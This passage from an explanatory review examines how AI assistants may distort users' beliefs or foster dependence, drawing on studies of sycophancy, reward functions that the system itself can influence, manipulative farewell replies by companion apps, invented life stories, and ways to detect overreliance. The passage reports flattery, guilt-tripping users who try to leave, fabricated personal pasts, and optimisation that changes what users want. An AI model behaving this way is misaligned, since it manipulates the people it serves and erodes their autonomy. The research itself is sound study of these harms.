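The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

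The rise coincided roughly with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. It may partly reflect a change in which conversations people choose to rate. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations carry this potential and 30 are complaints about simple failures. If better models eliminate those failures, the same 5 conversations are now out of 70, so their share rises from 5% to about 7%.

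Users gave more thumbs up than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This matters because developers use people's preferences as a training signal. The ratings also fit another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

Users rated conversations below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. The method partly explains this, because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it well. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them rated their conversations above average.

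### What transcripts leave out

*Who's in Charge?* examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the same person came back the next week more convinced. It also can't show what happened afterwards. For example, a user may tell Claude that she is leaving her partner and then stay, or she may leave and be glad of it years later. We also can't tell from a transcript what she would have done without the assistant, or whether a friend would have told her the same thing.

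It is often impossible to tell whether a belief is distorted. If Claude agrees that a user's partner is manipulative, the classifier detects a confident judgement about someone who isn't there to reply. But some partners are manipulative, and a user with such a partner may need to hear it.

Longer studies would help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using established values questionnaires to track how users' outlooks shift over time. However, participants in a controlled trial know that researchers are recording their conversations, so they may talk differently from people who use an assistant in private.

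### Influence that does people good

Advice is often meant to change someone's mind. A person who thinks antibiotics cure colds should leave a conversation with a different belief. Such a correction can last, as the trial by Corbett and Tangen found for misconceptions about psychology.

Good advice can also reduce the need for more of it. In the interview study *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the participants said that AI had helped them manage their relationships. One man who had struggled to pick up on hints credited AI for his having a girlfriend at all. People who found AI helpful tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to communicate well on their own. These are a small number of people judging their own progress, but they describe coming to rely less on an assistant that had influenced them a lot.

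*Who's in Charge?* defines disempowerment by whether a person ends up with accurate beliefs and acts on their own values. Under this definition, changed behaviour isn't disempowering in itself, and neither is deference, since people reasonably defer to doctors.

A natural test is whether people endorse the change on reflection. Someone who became more patient with her children after months of conversations with an assistant may be glad of its influence, and it would be odd to call her a victim. Endorsement may be the best evidence available for changes in values, since there may be no correct answer to compare them with. But it works badly for factual beliefs, because people who adopt a false belief usually endorse it, as the ratings of Claude conversations suggest.

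### Telling learning from undue influence

A person has learned something if their view changed because of evidence or reasons that hold up whether or not the assistant agrees. The assistant's influence is undue if the change depends on the agreement itself, or on the person not knowing how the assistant came to agree.

On questions of fact, researchers could test whether an assistant gives users real evidence or only echoes their own views by giving the same assistant to people who start on opposite sides. Real evidence should bring the two groups closer to the truth and so to each other, while an echo should leave each group surer of what it already thought. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that if an assistant only returns examples that fit each user's current guess, rational users each become more confident, but the average belief across many of them doesn't change. Researchers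 could also hide users' opinions from the assistant at random. If people change their minds only when the assistant can see what they think, they are probably responding to an echo.

A researcher could test an assistant's influence on a personal decision by showing the person what it would have said if they had leaned the other way. Suppose a woman has decided to leave her job, then learns that the assistant would have supported her just as warmly if she had leaned toward staying. If she still wants to leave, and can explain why to someone who disagrees, the decision is probably her own. The test isn't conclusive, because in Chandra and colleagues' simulations even users who knew about sycophancy could be misled. Asking her again some months later, after a period without the assistant, would give stronger evidence, as would seeing whether she can make her next decision of this kind without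 it.

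## Why would an assistant encourage dependence?

Suppose a user says she is going to bed, and her assistant replies that it will miss her. Training may have favoured affectionate replies because people rated them highly. The company may have instructed the assistant to keep people talking because longer conversations bring in more money. Or the assistant may be continuing the style of a conversation that has been affectionate for an hour. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. Deleting the company's instruction, for example, won't help much if the behaviour comes from training.

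### Training on quick ratings

Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People usually give these ratings after a short exchange, so a reply that pleases them immediately scores well, regardless of how it affects them over the following month. Early ratings can also overstate how much people will like an assistant later. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the appeal of warm assistants faded over four weeks.

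Collecting ratings over a longer period may not fix this, because by then the assistant may have changed the person who gives them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out this problem formally. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

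Write r(t, θ) for the rating that a person in state θ would give to session t. Over H sessions, a developer could then maximise at least three different totals:

- **Real-time reward** adds up r(t, θ(t)), so the person judges each session by the standards she holds at the time.
- **Initial reward** adds up r(t, θ(0)), so her original standards judge every session.
- **Final reward** adds up r(t, θ(H)), so the standards she ends up with judge every session.

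If θ never changes, the three totals are the same. If the assistant can change θ, they can favour different behaviour.

### One assistant, two verdicts

An assistant could follow either of two policies, or rules for how it behaves, over ten sessions with a user. Under Policy A, it answers her question and stops, and she rates every session 7. Under Policy B, it draws her into long personal conversations. She rates the first session 6, but that session changes what she wants from an assistant, and she rates every later session 9. By her original standards, she would have rated all ten sessions 6.

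| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Each of sessions 2 to 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Total by her standards at the time | 70 | 87 |
| Total by her original standards | 70 | 60 |
| Total by her final standards | 70 | 90 |

The last row assumes that she would also give the first session a 9 by her new standards. Policy B scores 17 points higher on the ratings she actually gives, but 10 points lower by the standards she started with.

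The user's original standards have the advantage that the assistant had not yet influenced them, but judging by them can penalise the assistant for teaching her something. Suppose the numbers are the same, but the user is learning Spanish. She wants translations, and policy B makes her speak instead. She dislikes the first lesson, then discovers that she enjoys speaking and rates the later ones 9. In a darker example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps maximising those preferences, it may go on encouraging these patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

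Her later standards aren't obviously right either, because an assistant can score well on them by changing her instead of serving her better. In another of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and gives it -100 points, but it turns him into a believer who gives 100 points to each one after it. By the third, the system's total score is positive. Bob ends up satisfied, but most people would still object to how the system changed him.

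The ratings do not distinguish the Spanish lessons from Bob's conversion. Someone has to judge whether the change was good, which requires information from outside the model, such as whether the user learned something true or gave up something she valued.

### Neither short nor long training avoids the problem

Policy B loses 6 to 7 when training covers one session but wins 15 to 14 when it covers two. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system can't learn influence that takes many steps if its training covers only a few. They also consider a simple case in which a person can switch once between two sets of standards and never switch back. They prove that if the person's long-run average rating after the switch is higher than any policy could earn without it, maximising real-time reward over a long enough period always favours changing the person.

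Training on only the first session can also favor a worse policy. Suppose policy C flatters the user and keeps her up late. She rates the first session 8, but she is tired afterwards and rates each of the other nine 5. Policy C's ratings total only 53 over ten sessions, but it beats both A and B on the first. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement today but erodes trust later.

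Ratings after short exchanges are therefore a good explanation for flattery and quick warmth, but a poor one for a strategy of changing what someone wants over several weeks, because training on short exchanges never rewards the later part of that strategy. If developers began training on months of a user's history, they could penalise policy C, but they would also start rewarding policy B.

Matching current training to one of these objectives is partly a matter of interpretation. Carroll and colleagues compare training recommender systems on clicks to optimizing real-time reward. They compare reinforcement learning from human feedback both to optimizing final reward, because people judge a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them, and to optimizing an objective limited to one step ahead. These comparisons rely on simplifications, and none is based on inspecting a company's training.

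### Limiting influence directly

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to hold. This rules out everything except doing nothing in Bob's case, but it may rule out very little in the ten-session example. If ten sessions without the assistant would be worth 50 points by either standard, policy B is allowed because it scores 60 by one and 90 by the other.

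Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also treat preferences as something that interaction forms, but they divide them into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. They would have an assistant improve a person's wellbeing within five constraints:

- It shouldn't set the layers against one another, for instance by feeding a wish for another hour of conversation in someone who values evenings with her family.
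- The person should endorse the course of events when she looks back at the end.
- Total influence should stay within a budget.
- Factual errors that shape her preferences shouldn't grow.
- When the assistant is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Looking back at the end does not exclude policy B, since the user has come to like it. The influence budget might. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

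Δ(t) = distance between E[θ(t)] under π and E[θ(t)] under π₀

The sum of Δ(t) over all sessions must stay below a budget, and each Δ(t) must stay below a cap. If the baseline does not change the user's standards and we measure the distance by the change in her ratings, policy B moves her by 3 points in each session from the second onwards. Over nine sessions this adds up to 27, so a budget of 30 would allow policy B but a budget of 20 would not.

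The formula counts a lasting change again in every session, so a tutor who teaches something in the first lesson uses more of the budget than one who teaches the same thing in the last. The cap limits the distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. An assistant could therefore move someone almost all the way to the cap in one session. Because the formula compares averages, it can also fail to detect an assistant that echoes its users. If chance remarks early on determine which extreme a user ends up at, as in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, her average position may hardly differ from the baseline.

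These problems are probably fixable, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational assistant may be a human tutor, and they admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction. Their framework makes the value judgement explicit but does not settle it. It is a sketch without data, and it leaves the distance measure, the budget and the baseline open.

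### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companies have a simpler reason to encourage dependence. Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, which tend to bring in more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at what happens when users try to leave.

Users said goodbye in 11.5% of about 20,800 conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on the older chatbot Cleverbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A farewell gives an app a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

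The researchers then tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and sent a farewell. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's answer was emotionally manipulative. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of answers were:

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
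| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

A model wrote these farewells, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells", and every conversation was short. The figures show how the apps answered a new user, not how often long-term users get such replies.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned the companion's reply to the goodbye. The table shows how much people wrote after that reply, and how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies in the audit.

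| Reply to the goodbye | Share in the audit | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | | 0.23 | 16 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |

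Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to send more messages in all the manipulative conditions. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations in which people had written back, they repeated that they wanted to leave, and many people were replying only to be polite.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of manipulation itself. The polite goodbye closes the conversation, while most of the other replies invite an answer, and no group received a friendly, open question for comparison. Participants said goodbye because the study told them to, so they may have had no real need to leave. Even the strongest tactic added less than a minute and a half, which is far from dependence. In another experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, so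 a company that used them might eventually lose money.

### Did anyone design it?

The researchers saw only what the apps wrote, not the instructions, training data or business decisions behind it, so these results don't show that companies chose to manipulate people. The difference between Flourish and the other apps fits the commercial explanation, since Flourish is a public benefit corporation focused on wellbeing and sold no premium extras at the time. But Flourish is only one app, and it may differ from the others in its underlying model as well as its incentives.

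The audit provides a little evidence against careful commercial tuning. The two most common tactics, complaining and begging, kept people for the shortest time in the experiment, while the most effective tactic was fairly rare. A company that had tested replies to maximise time in the app would probably have chosen a different mix, unless begging works much better on people who are already attached. Some of the behaviour may also come from how the characters were written. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, and may have written a jealous one to act that way.

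In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues describe seven ways chatbots exploit people's instinct to look after relationships: baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, coaxing them to keep talking, asking them for care, validating them excessively and making them doubt their own judgement. They found these patterns in interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI, in the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and in their own test conversations on Character.ai.

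Some of these patterns fit a business model closely. One user said of a companion that "when we argue, the free conversation limit gets used up really quickly", after which the user has to pay. Other patterns have no obvious commercial purpose. One participant asked the general-purpose assistant Claude for an essay, and it added an acknowledgement thanking its human romantic partner. She took this as a confession, and a relationship followed. It seems unlikely that a product team planned this. Hiniker and colleagues list a possible way to make money from every pattern, but this shows only that a motive could exist. They selected striking examples and don't report how common each pattern is.

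They also note that such patterns could arise as unintended by-products of training aimed at revenue. For example, a manager might ask for longer sessions, and engineers might then train the model on session length. The model could learn to plead with people who say goodbye, although nobody wrote or approved such replies. The company didn't design this behaviour, but it chose the target that produced it, and it can find out what the model has learned.

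Researchers can partly separate the effects of design from those of training by testing a model without a company's companion instructions. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) used this approach to study invented life stories. When a user shared a personal experience and asked for a similar one in return, a model made up a past, including pets and a recent breakup, on about 40% of turns. It still did so on 22% of turns with plain assistant instructions, which suggests that training had already produced the tendency. Chen could not determine from the data whether these stories make people more dependent.

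### When the conversation itself keeps the assistant in place

A possessive style can also continue simply because it is already in the conversation. Chen tested how long this lasts, using a measure called relational positioning, which scores replies from 0 to 6. A reply that directs the user towards other people scores 0, a neutral one scores 3, and one that presents the assistant as the user's only support scores 6. Warmth isn't supposed to affect the score. An affectionate reply should score low if it suggests messaging a sister and high if it claims nobody else understands the user.

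Two language models scored the replies, and on replies written as a test, they separated position from warmth perfectly. Human raters agreed well on extreme replies (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on replies in the middle. Showing the scoring models the whole conversation did not make them agree more. The measure can therefore distinguish two very different assistants, but it can't track a gradual change from one to the other.

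The main experiment worked as follows:

1. Hidden instructions led the model either to encourage dependence or to keep clear boundaries, and a conversation built up in that style.
2. Chen replaced the instructions with generic ones and continued both conversations with the same neutral messages.
3. At each point of interest, Chen copied the conversation, added a fixed neutral message, scored the reply and threw the copy away, so that measuring didn't affect what came next.

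The two kinds of conversation stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point index of behaviour after the original instructions were gone. The gap reached its full size within about six turns and didn't grow in conversations of up to 36 turns. Shuffling the early turns had little effect. When Chen inserted turns that pushed the assistant in another direction, its behaviour hardly recovered while those turns remained, but it returned to the earlier level once Chen deleted them.

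This is lock-in with respect to the instructions, since the behaviour outlasts them, but not with respect to the conversation, since deleting the text that still carries the behaviour removes the effect. A developer who corrects an assistant's instructions halfway through a long conversation may therefore see little improvement until the user starts a new conversation.

The relational position also persisted more in some tests than in others. In one comparison, it kept 46% of its original strength, while preferences about topics kept 58% and facts about the user kept 78%. Chen calls these figures comparable, although 46% is the lowest. In short conversations, the assistant drifted back to a single normal position.

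Chen used small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no human participants. The conversations came from controlled prompts and public collections, not the logs of companion products. One check started from existing dialogue in a dependent style, with no special instructions, and the style also persisted. Mehta and colleagues' logs from deluded users are consistent with this, since the chatbots' own earlier messages had the largest average influence in them. But the result has not been replicated on ordinary companion logs, and the experiment shows only why an assistant might keep encouraging dependence, not whether the user becomes dependent.

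### What carries over for the person

People don't seem to settle into a fixed position so quickly. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, 24 students had ten daily voice conversations of about five minutes with an assistant that remembered earlier sessions. After each conversation, they used seven-point scales to rate familiarity, comfort with self-disclosure, how well the assistant seemed to remember and understand them, the quality of the conversation, and enjoyment.

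Only comfort with self-disclosure grew reliably, by 0.08 points per session, or about 0.7 points over the study. A good conversation made that day's session more enjoyable but didn't predict anything about the next one. When students felt better remembered, however, they were more comfortable with disclosure in the following session, by 0.17 points for each point on the memory rating, and greater comfort went with more enjoyment.

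This suggests a loop that can form without a manipulative company or a mistake in training. A user who feels remembered reveals more, which gives the assistant more personal material to bring up next time. The evidence that disclosure leads users to feel remembered later is weaker, because that link was no longer significant in a stricter analysis.

Every student had an assistant with memory, so the study can't show what effect memory had. Students who enjoyed one session felt better remembered in the next, even though the system worked the same way throughout. Since memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' randomised trial, feeling remembered may matter more than what the assistant stores.

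The students' ratings also changed abruptly. The researchers called a change between sessions a crash if it was more than one standard deviation below the average change, and a surge if it was more than one standard deviation above. After the assistant forgot the name of her cat, one student stopped trying to build a relationship with it and used it for speaking practice instead. In Chen's experiment, by contrast, an assistant's position did not change until someone deleted the text it was based on.

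Surges in enjoyment lasted in 21 of 28 cases, while enjoyment recovered after 11 of 21 crashes. The researchers report this difference as highly significant, but simply comparing the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.1. With so few events, the difference is weak evidence that good moments have more lasting effects than bad ones.

### Do relationships with AI have attractors?

An attractor is a state that a system returns to after something pushes it away, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. If relationships between people and assistants had attractors, a dependent relationship might re-establish itself after a break or a change in the assistant's manner. Zhou, Luo and Chen (2026), in *Human-AI Coevolution Dynamics*, claim to have found such attractors. They describe a relationship by four quantities (emotion, relationship, memory and personality) and state eight "theorems"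 about how these develop, but prove none of them.

For evidence, Zhou and colleagues had models label each turn of 2,400 dialogues from a Chinese collection for qualities such as trust and intimacy. The dialogues had about 14,700 turns in total, or roughly six each, which is very short for a theory of long-term relationships. When they plotted trust against intimacy, most turns fell into two dense regions, which they interpreted as attractors.

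Dense regions don't establish attractors, because many conversations can be in the same region without being pulled back when they leave it. The labelling model may also assign certain scores too often, which would produce clusters whatever the conversations were like. Zhou and colleagues didn't disturb any conversations to see whether they returned to their earlier state.

Zhou and colleagues' own stability scores contradict their theory's falsifiable prediction. Their first theorem holds that emotion changes fastest, followed by relationship, memory and personality. Emotion is the least stable in their results (0.866), but memory comes next (0.946), then personality (0.983), and relationship is the most stable (1.000). They nevertheless count this as support.

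They also report that "social intelligence" rises as "social cognitive energy" falls, with a correlation of −0.39. Some correlation is unsurprising because both scores use the same labels for trust and engagement. It is more troubling that the social intelligence score rises when a user becomes more emotionally dependent on the assistant, because a developer who optimised for it would be training the assistant to encourage dependence.

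The theory mostly redescribes its labelled data in the language of physics. Chen's experiment came closer to testing it by pushing the assistant away from its position. In long conversations, the assistant showed almost no tendency to return. Chen also withdrew an earlier claim that the assistant has two stable states. To test for attractors in people, researchers could have an assistant forget something important about randomly chosen users and see whether their trust returns to its earlier level.

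## Can growing dependence be detected early?

Hours of use are a poor warning sign of growing dependence, though they would be the easiest to monitor because companies already record them. Heavy use can be harmless, and people can find even a short nightly conversation hard to give up. In Suh and colleagues' year-long follow-up, people's motives for using AI predicted problematic use better than frequency of use did.

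Heavy use is a reason to look more closely at someone, since the heaviest users in the MIT and OpenAI trial had the worst outcomes. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* adds that heavy users' conversations had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names.

Better signs of dependence come from what makes reliance a problem. A person may try to cut down but keep going back (compulsion), say that only the assistant understands her (exclusivity), or let it decide whether she is right to be angry with her sister (loss of autonomy). Her use may also displace sleep, schoolwork or time with other people. Most of these signs appear after dependence has begun, so detecting it early usually means detecting it before it causes serious harm.

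### Fourteen behaviours to look for in a transcript

Nguyen and colleagues drew on 44 earlier studies to list 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance that an observer can recognise in a user's messages. They group these behaviours into three broad kinds: treating the AI as a social partner, relying on it in ways that can replace other people or one's own judgement, and distress when the relationship is disrupted. They list 35 harms to the user separately, such as loneliness or lost confidence, so that attachment doesn't count as harm by definition.

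Three to five people independently labelled each of the 114 conversations, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority supported. The table shows agreement before discussion, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers then tested whether three open language models could reproduce the labels. The models' F1 score combines the share of flagged messages that were correct with the share of true cases the model found, and 1 is perfect.

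| Behaviour | Times seen | Conversations | Human agreement | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | 608 | 35 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Relies on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Lets it judge feelings or major decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Is upset when it breaks its role | 42 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
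| Takes on a mood from it | 32 | 9 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Fears losing it | 27 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Makes it part of their identity | 26 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Feels hurt after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Calls it uniquely understanding | 16 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Says it makes them less lonely | 7 | 4 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Says they need other people less | 5 | 5 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Can't stop returning | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |

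The two most common behaviours make up 62% of the total and are the least worrying, since people share their private lives with anyone they like talking to. The last two come closest to dependence, and the models missed all six examples of them. The high scores also somewhat overstate the models' performance, because each is the best of up to 24 combinations of model and prompt on the same data, and the examples of several behaviours came from only a handful of people.

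The signs were concentrated in a few relationships. Five conversations contained 61% of the user turns with any of these behaviours, while the median conversation with at least one such turn had four. One participant treated a companion called Alaric as a romantic partner. She told it she felt guilty about not making more time for it, and complained that it no longer sent her poems and flowers. The signs recurred in such cases, but most of the histories with usable dates were too short to show whether they became more frequent over time.

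The researchers found harm in 12 of the 114 conversations, so at least 60 of the 72 conversations with signs of overreliance showed no harm. Part of the overlap between signs and harm comes from the definitions, because the list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment". An early-warning system would need the 14 behaviours to predict later harm, and nobody has yet tested whether they do.

### What teenagers describe

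People rarely tell a chatbot that it is keeping them from sleeping, but some write about it elsewhere. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI chatbots that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One user talked to a chatbot almost every day and gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept choosing the chatbot even though exams were close. A third had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable.

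Parents and teachers would not see some of these problems. One student did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, and kept thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot wasn't real. Checking for poor grades or confusion about what a chatbot is would not have identified these two students.

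The posts can't show how common such experiences are, but they are useful for deciding what to ask teenagers. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts that combined attachment with distress or impairment, and had a model extract quotations, giving priority to dependence. Nobody verified the writers' ages. People also tend to post once they have noticed a problem.

### What each kind of evidence can miss

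| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Feelings, motives, sleep, time with other people | Problems people don't notice or admit, and changes between surveys |
| Transcripts | Exclusivity, deference and distress in the user's own words | Anything the user doesn't tell the assistant |
| Usage logs | Time of day, frequency, returns after an attempt to stop | Why someone came back, and what the use replaced |
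| Simulated users | How an assistant behaves in a long, risky conversation | Whether a real person would become dependent |

These sources can disagree about the same people. In Zhao and colleagues' removal trial, participants gave up AI for two weeks. Afterwards they reported using it less, but their logs showed no significant difference. Logs may reveal compulsion better than transcripts do, since they record when someone deletes an app and reinstalls it two days later. But they are easy to misread, because a teenager using AI at 3 a.m. on school nights produces the same pattern as a nurse on night shifts.

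Researchers can also have a model estimate a person's questionnaire score from her messages, so she doesn't have to answer the questions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are weak unless someone has validated them for that purpose, and that a person may have a problem without mentioning it.

Simulated users let researchers study harmful conversations without exposing anyone to them. But simulations become less realistic as they get longer, can reproduce stereotypes about the people they imitate, and can't reveal risks absent from the model's training data. Simulated users also don't actually lose sleep, so displacement appears only if the researchers or the model write it into the story.

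Combining logs, transcripts and questionnaires would help detect growing dependence early, but few people have access to all three. Companies hold most of the long-run logs and transcripts, while academics usually have the questionnaires.

### How many users are affected?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI looked for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* estimated that millions of people each week sent messages that suggested either emotional dependence or plans for self-harm.

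OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially, because these events are so rare that small differences in measurement have a large effect. The post gives no error rates for the detector. A weekly figure also leaves out people who show signs only in other weeks, so the share affected over a year could be considerably higher.

Other figures are much larger because they measure something else. iDNES.cz's *Přibývá lidí, kteří sdílejí s umělou inteligencí osobní informace* reports that nearly a third of respondents in a May 2026 survey by Elon University and The Washington Post considered the chatbot they used most a friend. That is about 200 times OpenAI's percentage, but the survey focused on about 1,000 people who regularly used AI for emotional and social questions, and considering a chatbot a friend isn't the same as depending on it.

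*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a newer figure that The New York Times published in November 2026. The 15% is a share of conversations, not users, and most people who ask for advice aren't dependent, so it doesn't update the 0.15% figure.

### Why most flagged users would be unaffected

Suppose a detector catches 90% of affected users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If OpenAI's estimate is right, 1,500 of every million weekly users are affected. The detector flags 1,350 of them, but it also flags 9,985 of the 998,500 who are unaffected. Only about 12% of the flagged users are therefore affected. In general,

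share of flagged users who are affected = s · p / (s · p + f · (1 − p))

where p is the share of all users who are affected, s is the share of them the detector catches, and f is the share of other users it wrongly flags. The table shows how different changes to the detector would affect the result.

| Change to the detector | Flagged users who are affected | Affected users missed, of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
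| None | 12% | 150 |
| Catches every affected user | 13% | 0 |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest instead of 1% | 57% | 150 |
| Checks only the heaviest tenth of users, if half of those affected are among them | 40% | 825 |
| Requires flags in two sessions, if its errors are independent | 92% | 285 |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few affected users. Hours of use can help, because a larger share of heavy users are affected, but checking only heavy users misses everyone else. Requiring two flags looks best, but it relies on the unlikely assumption that a user's false alarms are independent of each other. A novelist who drafts love letters with an assistant, for example, may set off the detector in every session. The calculation still supports Nguyen and colleagues' advice to act on recurring patterns rather than single messages.

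Their own detectors face the same problem, because one in five test messages was a true case. When one combination of models flagged a message as showing trust in the AI's personal advice, it was right 89% of the time, and it caught 94% of the true cases. But only 1.6% of user turns in the full collection showed such trust, so with the same error rates, about a third of the flags there would be correct. The drop might be smaller in practice, since the researchers deliberately made half of the other test messages hard to tell apart from true cases.

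In the original example, the detector flags about seven unaffected people for each affected one. Acting on a flag does more good than harm only if it helps an affected person more than about seven times as much as it harms an unaffected one. Asking a user what she thinks before giving advice could meet that standard, because it takes her a few seconds. Cutting off her access or contacting a relative probably wouldn't. One user in the study of teenagers' posts had relied on an app to manage their mental health, then lost access to it because of an age limit. A false alarm could likewise cut off someone with little other support. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone shouldn't justify a high-stakes response.

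Mehr News' *اوپن ای آی میزان استفاده روزانه نوجوانان از چت بات* reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers using more than a dozen accounts. In many cases, alerts to parents came late or not at all after conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Dependence that grows slowly is probably harder to detect than these acute risks, which users often state openly.

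### The privacy cost of following one person

To find out whether signs of dependence recur, a system has to link one person's conversations over weeks or months. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could become surveillance, and that a company could reuse the results to increase engagement. A list of users who struggle to stay away would be valuable to a business that earns more when people stay longer. The conversations also contain details about partners and relatives who never agreed to be monitored.

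One way to reduce the privacy risk is to store less. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its internal tests, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes that could affect later conversations.

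Safety summaries don't cover emotional reliance, and keeping notes only briefly would work less well for it than for a suicidal crisis, which may develop within days. Dependence can take months, and the early notes would be gone by then. A system could instead delete the text and keep a single score that rises with each sign of dependence and fades between sessions. A leak would then reveal less, but neither the user nor a reviewer could check whether the score was justified.

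Mitchell and colleagues suggest federated logging, in which data stay on users' devices and only summary results are sent, and local differential privacy, in which each device adds random noise to what it reports. For example, a device could report truthfully half the time and otherwise answer yes or no at random. If 0.15% of users were affected, 25.075% of devices would report yes, compared with 25% if nobody were. Across 100 million users, a company could estimate the true share to within about 0.02 percentage points. But a person whose device reported yes would have less than a 0.5% chance of being affected, so the company could track how common dependence is without being able to find the people who need help.

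Public posts can also reveal a trend without anyone following individuals. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) describes a project that analysed 137,154 posts and claims its system could have detected rising emotional dependence months before it became a public issue. The claim was made in hindsight, when the right signal is easier to pick out.

Helping a particular person requires information about that person, but the company doesn't have to receive it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent for long studies, which lets people revisit their permission as the research goes on. A detector could also run on the user's own device and show the result only to her. Nguyen and colleagues took a step towards this by using open models on their own machines to analyse the donated conversations, but the smallest of those models has 31 billion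 parameters, which is too large for an ordinary phone.

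## Which changes in an assistant's behaviour limit dependence?

A company that detects dependence can change how its assistant behaves instead of cutting off access. For example, it can make the assistant less affectionate, more willing to disagree or quicker to encourage contact with other people. Except for reduced affection, much of the evidence on these changes is about what the assistant writes rather than how its users fare.

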